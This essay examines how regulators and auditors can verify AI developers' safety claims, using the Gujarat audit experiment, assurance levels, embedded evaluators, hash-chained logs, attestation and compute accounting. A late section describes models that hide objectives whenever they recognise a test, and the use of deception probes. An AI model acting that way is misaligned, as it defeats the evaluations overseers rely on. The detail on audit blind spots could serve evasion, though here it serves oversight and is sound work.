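Harmed users are another source of evidence. In the summer of 2025, journalists reported a series of cases in which long conversations with chatbots had fed people's delusions, followed in some cases by hospital treatment or suicide. Kirgis and colleagues note that several lawsuits have followed, and that AI companies tend to dismiss the most extreme cases as individual tragedies. The claims in a lawsuit are unproven at first, but a court can order the company to hand over internal records that researchers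 could not obtain.

Incident databases collect such cases, often from news reports. They can disprove a claim that a certain harm never happens, but they are poor at measuring how often it happens. If a database lists 20 chatbot cases in one quarter and 60 in the next, the harm may have tripled, or more journalists may have started looking for it. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, so even a harm that affected one in a million of them would produce 800 cases, and most would probably never reach a newspaper.

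Employees can see things that outsiders can't, including missed tests, exemptions from filters and models in internal use. Suppose a chatbot company reports that its safety classifier screens 100% of conversations, and an engineer produces a dated message exempting one product. The message disproves the claim, but it doesn't show how many conversations went unscreened, and the engineer may not know whether a colleague reversed the exemption a week later. Documents are more useful than recollections because others can check them, as Reuters did with Meta's internal memos on scam advertisements.

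The chance that someone speaks up depends on how many people know. If five engineers know about an exemption and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 23%. If 50 know, it is 92%. An employee who fears dismissal or a lawsuit is less likely to come forward, and one with a grievance may exaggerate. The absence of whistleblowers is therefore weak evidence that a company is keeping its promises, especially where only a few engineers would know about a broken one.

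## Checking the developer's data at its source

A regulator can't count on an employee coming forward, so many industries use auditors, outsiders who look at a company's records before anyone has summarised them. But auditors also need a reason to tell the truth, because in most markets the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the following year.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

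Some of the best evidence on this arrangement comes from the state of Gujarat in western India, which since 1996 has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private firm visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution control board. Safeguards included a three-year limit on how long a firm could audit the same plant without a break, and the board's power to strike off firms that filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while honest measurement at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

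Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that fell under the audit rule and randomly assigned about half of them to new terms for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, whatever they reported.
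- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took repeat measurements at a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors. Auditors under the old system had reported 7% of airborne particle readings above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. The table shows the share of readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

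| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The engineers' readings didn't bunch just below the limit as the auditors' did. Both sets would have bunched there if plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, so the auditors must have made up many of their readings.

Under the old system, the engineers found 56% of readings across all pollutants within the limits, and the auditors reported 29 percentage points more. The new system removed about four-fifths of this excess. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance rates 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new system, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

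About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants on the new terms. Most of the drop was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the board used its harshest penalties mostly against the worst polluters, so honest reports mattered most to them. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the drop depends partly on a few extreme readings at plants on the old terms. Capping these readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

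Duflo and her co-authors tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but this comparison was not randomised. They also warn that the engineers might start colluding with the auditors if the system ran longer.

A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes a separate trial in which the board increased its own inspections from about two a year to about four. The inspectors cited more violations, but the preliminary estimate was that pollution fell by only 0.1 standard deviations, which was too imprecise to distinguish no effect from one about as large as the audit reform's.

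### What carries over to AI

An auditor who depends on a client for next year's contract has the same incentives whether the client is an AI developer or a dye works. AI regulators could copy the central fund by charging every developer a fee and paying the auditors from it. They could also copy the repeat measurements by having a second team regrade a random fifth of the conversations an auditor had graded. If the engineers in Gujarat rechecked a random fifth of the plants, an auditor who falsified the readings at ten plants had an 89% chance that at least one of them would be rechecked.

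Random assignment of auditors is harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms for several hundred plants, whereas AI has a few large developers and a few evaluators able to examine them. An evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and her co-authors suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this initial learning takes a lot of time.

The engineers in Gujarat could put their own instrument in the chimney, but an AI auditor who wants to know how a chatbot treated its users has to read logs that the developer wrote. There is also no standard method for deciding what counts as a breach. The pollution board could act on what it learned, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. The experiment gives no reason to expect that honest audits would change the behaviour of a company that faces no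 penalty for what they find.

### How much an auditor has to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how far readers can rely on an audit. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor still assumes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Most of what the company says is true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
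| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | The samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and staff; continuous monitoring | The monitoring works as intended | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections | Nobody has an entirely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

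Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though possible by late 2027 if investment began soon. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI models and would probably get more work if developers adopted the scheme.

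An AAL-1 audit does little to catch drift, because the auditor examines one system for a few weeks and the developer can change a filter or a system prompt the day after. AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors verify that the model they examined is the one customers receive. Brundage and colleagues also warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly approves a company's flagship product and readers assume the approval covers all its models, including riskier ones used internally. They want every audit report to list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and they want those conclusions to lapse automatically when the conditions change.

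The rules on payment become stricter with each level. At AAL-2, auditors must disclose their terms, have other sources of income and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. The requirement that someone other than the audited company pay them starts only at AAL-3. If auditors of AI developers behave like those in Gujarat, the conflict of interest remains at the two levels that are feasible today.

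### Auditors on the company's staff

Banks and listed companies also have internal auditors, employees who check how the company manages its risks and report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how this could work at an AI developer. Internal auditors could test the models, the systems around them (such as logging, access controls and monitoring) or the company's decision-making. Tests of a model give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities but go out of date quickly as users find new jailbreaks. Logging and access controls change more slowly, and they can lapse without anyone outside the company noticing.

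Internal auditors can in principle see everything, and they can return every month without a new contract. They could, for instance, check whether the imaginary chatbot company's list of exempt products matches the traffic its classifier actually screens. Frequency matters because major models appear roughly every 110 days, according to figures Gomez and colleagues cite, so a yearly audit would happen about once for every three releases.

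The weakness of internal auditors is their limited independence, since the company pays them. Gomez and colleagues note that staying independent is difficult in a fast-moving business that its founder still leads. One option they consider is for a chief audit executive on the staff to bring in outside specialists and give each of them only the information they need. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice are already expected to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages systemic risks properly, but the code does not specify whether that should be an internal auditor or an outsider. Since internal auditors usually report only to the board, the public benefits from their work only if the board acts on it.

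### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of the month, the largest American developers signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

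Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had pressed for this kind of access. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Such testing could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which arose earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take a developer's specific safety claims, try to confirm or refute each one, and publish the result. This method would suit a claim like "our classifier screens all conversations" but not one as vague as "we take safety seriously".

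Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that no one who has other significant business with a developer should serve as its embedded evaluator. The arrangement resembles Gujarat's old system, except that Accenture could lose a partnership as well as a fee. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding remain unsettled, and has discussed trials in which non-profit evaluators would use their own money.

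METR started work inside Anthropic in October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR has employee-like access and will publish the results of its risk assessments. It had already reviewed several of the company's Risk Reports over the previous year. The biosecurity group SecureBio is also an evaluator. The METR team has six members. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He argues that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, so readers should treat their findings as the results of a pilot. This is a good reason for evaluators to check a few claims thoroughly and list what they did not check.

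OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calls the four organizations credible partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to sign. But he concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention that stronger pledge. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI had drifted from a promise about outside scrutiny within about two months. He hopes that OpenAI will use this first phase to move toward full access.

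Evaluators also depend on staff who feel free to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC story republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But one of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A developer could reduce that fear by publishing a rule on what employees may tell an evaluator without asking permission.

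### What the law can compel

All of these arrangements are voluntary, and a developer can narrow or end them. The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office stronger powers. The office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer neither chooses nor pays these experts, which avoids the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat. The office can ask for access through an API or to the source code, and a developer that refuses risks the same maximum fine as for breaking the rules on models. But the office investigates particular concerns, so it would not notice a gradual change in a safeguard unless something prompted it to look.

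The results from Gujarat suggest that Illinois's yearly audits, required from 2028, will be much less useful if each developer picks and pays its own auditor. California's first attempt at a safety law, SB 1047, would have required a third party to judge a developer's safety, according to *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026). The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and the law that followed, SB 53, relies on disclosure and incident reports instead.

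### A log that exposes later edits

Even an auditor with full access needs to know that the logs are the originals. A developer that expects an audit in March could delete January's worst conversations in February. Cryptographic methods that take little computing can expose such edits.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. In a hash-chained log, the developer calculates the hash of each record together with the hash before it:

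*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, record *n*)

If the developer later edits record 500, *h*₅₀₀ changes, and so does every hash after it. The developer could recalculate all of them. To guard against this, it sends the newest hash to the auditor every day. A rewritten log would end in a different hash from the one the auditor already holds.

This takes very little storage or computation. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so the hashes for the imaginary company's ten million weekly conversations would take up 320 megabytes. One ordinary processor could calculate the hashes in a few minutes if each conversation is 10 kilobytes.

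Checking a single record in a long chain is slow, because the auditor has to recalculate everything that follows it. A tree of hashes, or Merkle tree, avoids this. The developer hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains for the whole week. With ten million records, the developer needs to supply only 24 hashes to prove that a particular conversation is in the week's log.

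Users can still delete their conversations. The company erases the text but keeps the hash, with a dated note of the reason, so the auditor can count deletions and ask about a sudden rise. The company should also mix a secret random value into each record before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who guessed the exact text of a short message could confirm the guess from its hash.

### Regrading a random sample

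The auditor can now draw a sample that the company could not have prepared for. The company first sends the hash for the week's log and the number of records. The auditor then picks record numbers using a random value that neither side could have known in advance, such as the next day's lottery draw, and the company hands over those conversations with their proofs. If the company can't produce a record and can't explain why it was deleted, that counts as a breach. If the company had blanked out one record in a thousand, a sample of 3,000 would include at least one of them 95% of the time.

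The auditor uses such a sample mainly to estimate the recall of the company's detector. In one week the detector flags 27,000 of the ten million conversations, and the company reports a breach rate of 0.27%. The auditor's staff regrade 1,000 of the flagged conversations and 20,000 that the detector passed.

| Detector's verdict | Conversations | Regraded | True breaches in sample | Estimated breaches in total |
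|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 24,300 |
| Passed | 9,973,000 | 20,000 | 30 | 14,960 |

The estimated recall is 24,300 / (24,300 + 14,960), or about 62%, and the true breach rate is about 0.39%. If the company had claimed a recall of 90%, we would expect about five breaches in the sample of passed conversations, and chance could not plausibly explain the 30 that were found.

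The estimate is still rough, because allowing for chance in the count of 30, recall could be between 53% and 71%. A sample of only 2,000 passed conversations would contain about three breaches, and the range would be 36% to 89%, which is too wide to be useful. Regrading all 21,000 conversations takes 350 hours at a minute each.

The auditor's graders make mistakes too. If they wrongly marked one harmless conversation in a thousand as a breach, they would add about 20 false breaches to the sample of passed conversations. The auditor should have a second person independently regrade every apparent breach before counting it. The graders shouldn't see how the detector classified a conversation, because that might influence their grading.

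### Proving which model ran

A developer can also use special hardware to prove what it is running. Some processors contain a secure enclave, a protected area that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Attestation works in four steps:

1. The auditor reviews a version of the service, including the model's weights, system prompt, filters and surrounding code, and records its hash.
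2. When the service starts, the processor calculates the hash of everything it has loaded into the enclave.
3. The auditor sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs this number and the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The random number prevents the company from replaying an old answer.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the two hashes.

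If someone changes one word of the system prompt, the hashes no longer match, but the check only detects changes to what the hash covers. xAI traced Grok's 16-hour failure in July 2025 to upstream code. An attestation of the published prompt alone would have matched throughout, while one that also covered the upstream code would have failed as soon as the update went live.

An attestation also covers only the machine that produced it. A company could show the auditor compliant servers and send its customers to others. The auditor could catch this by using the chatbot as an ordinary customer and demanding an attestation from whichever server replied. The developer or its cloud provider also houses the machines and can open them up, so Brundage and colleagues would have auditors at AAL-4 take some chips apart to look for tampering.

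Enclaves can also protect both sides during a test. The developer loads its model, the evaluator loads secret test questions, and only the scores come out. OpenMined's PySyft software has run such tests with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips, but Brundage and colleagues note that these tests involved only small systems not in commercial use. Seth and Sankarapu think enclaves can handle some tests of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters today. For models above about 405 billion parameters, they consider the extra computation prohibitive.

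### Records that never existed

Hash chains, random samples and attestation can prove that nobody altered a record, but not that the company recorded everything or labelled the records correctly. If the chatbot company never logs a business customer's traffic, its hash chain will still be valid even though that customer's conversations are missing. If it files an experiment with an unreleased model under "software maintenance", the hash will preserve the wrong label. Similarly, Cruise's written crash reports omitted the dragging of the pedestrian from the start, so checking them for later alterations would not have revealed it.

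Auditors can catch some omissions by planting conversations. They talk to the chatbot through ordinary accounts, keep copies, and later ask the company to prove that each conversation is in the log. If the company fails to log 5% of conversations at random, an auditor who plants 60 has a 95% chance of detecting it. Duflo and her co-authors cite a similar idea from economic theory, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the person paid to monitor it reports the change. The method works only on products the auditor can access. Embedded evaluators with an employee's access could also plant conversations in the company's internal tools.

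Another check is compute accounting, in which the auditor compares the computing power a company has with the work it declares. A company with 10,000 chips has 1.68 million chip-hours a week. If its declared training, testing and customer traffic add up to 1.5 million, it has to explain the other 180,000. Idle or broken chips will account for some of the gap, but a large undeclared training run would be hard to hide.

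Small omissions would be easy to hide. In the earlier example, the company's staff held 500,000 conversations a week with an unreleased model. If each takes 30 seconds on one chip, they use about 4,200 chip-hours, or 0.25% of the total, far less than the time chips normally sit idle. Brundage and colleagues consider accurate compute accounting technically difficult and expect auditors at the lower levels to take the company's figures on trust, so embedded evaluators and whistleblowers are still needed. A person who works alongside the staff may hear about a tool that nobody logs.

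An auditor can also check for wrong labels by drawing a few records from each category and reading the underlying content. Routine categories such as "software maintenance" deserve the same attention as "safety incidents", because a company that wanted to hide a safety incident would file it under another category.

### Claims that behaviour cannot settle

Even complete and correct records may not provide the evidence a law requires. Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape human control. Developers mostly offer tests of the model's behaviour. But a model that hides an objective whenever it recognises a test leaves the same record as a model without one. More tests of the same kind don't help, because both models will pass them.

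One study compared the evidence that 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks seem to require with the access that independent evaluators normally get. In each of the seven cases it examined most closely, that access was insufficient for at least one claim. The comparison involves a good deal of judgement, and the study checked only four of the 21 against the original texts.

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical test that uses the model's internal values to estimate whether it is being deceptive. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at those rates, if only one answer in a thousand were deceptive, more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms.

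They therefore propose a trial that combines three kinds of evidence:

- a probe that predicts when the model will, say, refuse to help with a biological weapon;
- an experiment that disables parts of the model to find those that cause the refusal;
- a comparison showing that these internal features appeared during safety training.

An independent body would set the pass marks in advance. The evaluator would repeat the work in a secure enclave with a fixed budget, for example one day on an H100 chip, and publish the result whatever it was. At rental prices of a few dollars an hour, the computing would cost about $100, though the experts' time would cost far more. Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that evidence from inside a model may be just as fragile as evidence from its behaviour. They reply that agreement between three different methods is harder to fake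 than any one result, and that if the trial fails, governments should ask developers for narrower claims.

Most commitments monitored for compliance drift don't concern a model's hidden objectives. Promises to refuse certain requests, screen all traffic or test every three months are narrow, and Seth and Sankarapu agree that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrow claims. A developer can also promise controls that limit the damage whatever the model's objectives are, such as isolating every test from the internet and requiring a person to approve risky actions. An auditor can check those controls with logs and attestation. Seth and Sankarapu answer that laws often set requirements for the model itself, and controls can't show whether it meets them. That is true, but regulators can enforce promises about controls today, which they cannot yet do for promises about hidden objectives.

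### Secrets, users and security

Deep access also creates risks. A model's weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, and each auditor with access to them gives thieves another way they could steal them. An auditor who serves several developers might also carry secrets from one to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods from other industries, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops, and letting only part of the team see the most sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues add time limits on access. All of these precautions slow an audit, and an auditor who can't take records away has more trouble proving later what the records contained.

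Most of the checks above require much less than access to the model's weights. To verify a hash chain or estimate recall, an auditor needs the logged conversations but not the model. A company therefore can't justify refusing every form of access on security grounds.

Auditing conversations also intrudes on users' privacy. The 21,000 conversations in the recall example could include medical questions, family quarrels and confessions, and the people who wrote them probably didn't expect an outside auditor to read them. The company could sample only users who have agreed to share their data, but someone planning a crime is unlikely to be among them. It could remove names and addresses first, as long as the auditor compares a few edited conversations with the originals to make sure the editing hasn't removed the breaches too. Graders could also work in a secure room and take out only the totals,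 since the auditor in the example needs to keep only four numbers from each week's log.

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it relies on evaluators to read the material and publish reasoned conclusions. This works only if the developer can't use the same argument to remove an embarrassing finding. An audit contract could let the developer request cuts for security but leave the decision to someone else, such as the regulator. It could also guarantee the auditor's right to publish a list of the records the developer withheld.
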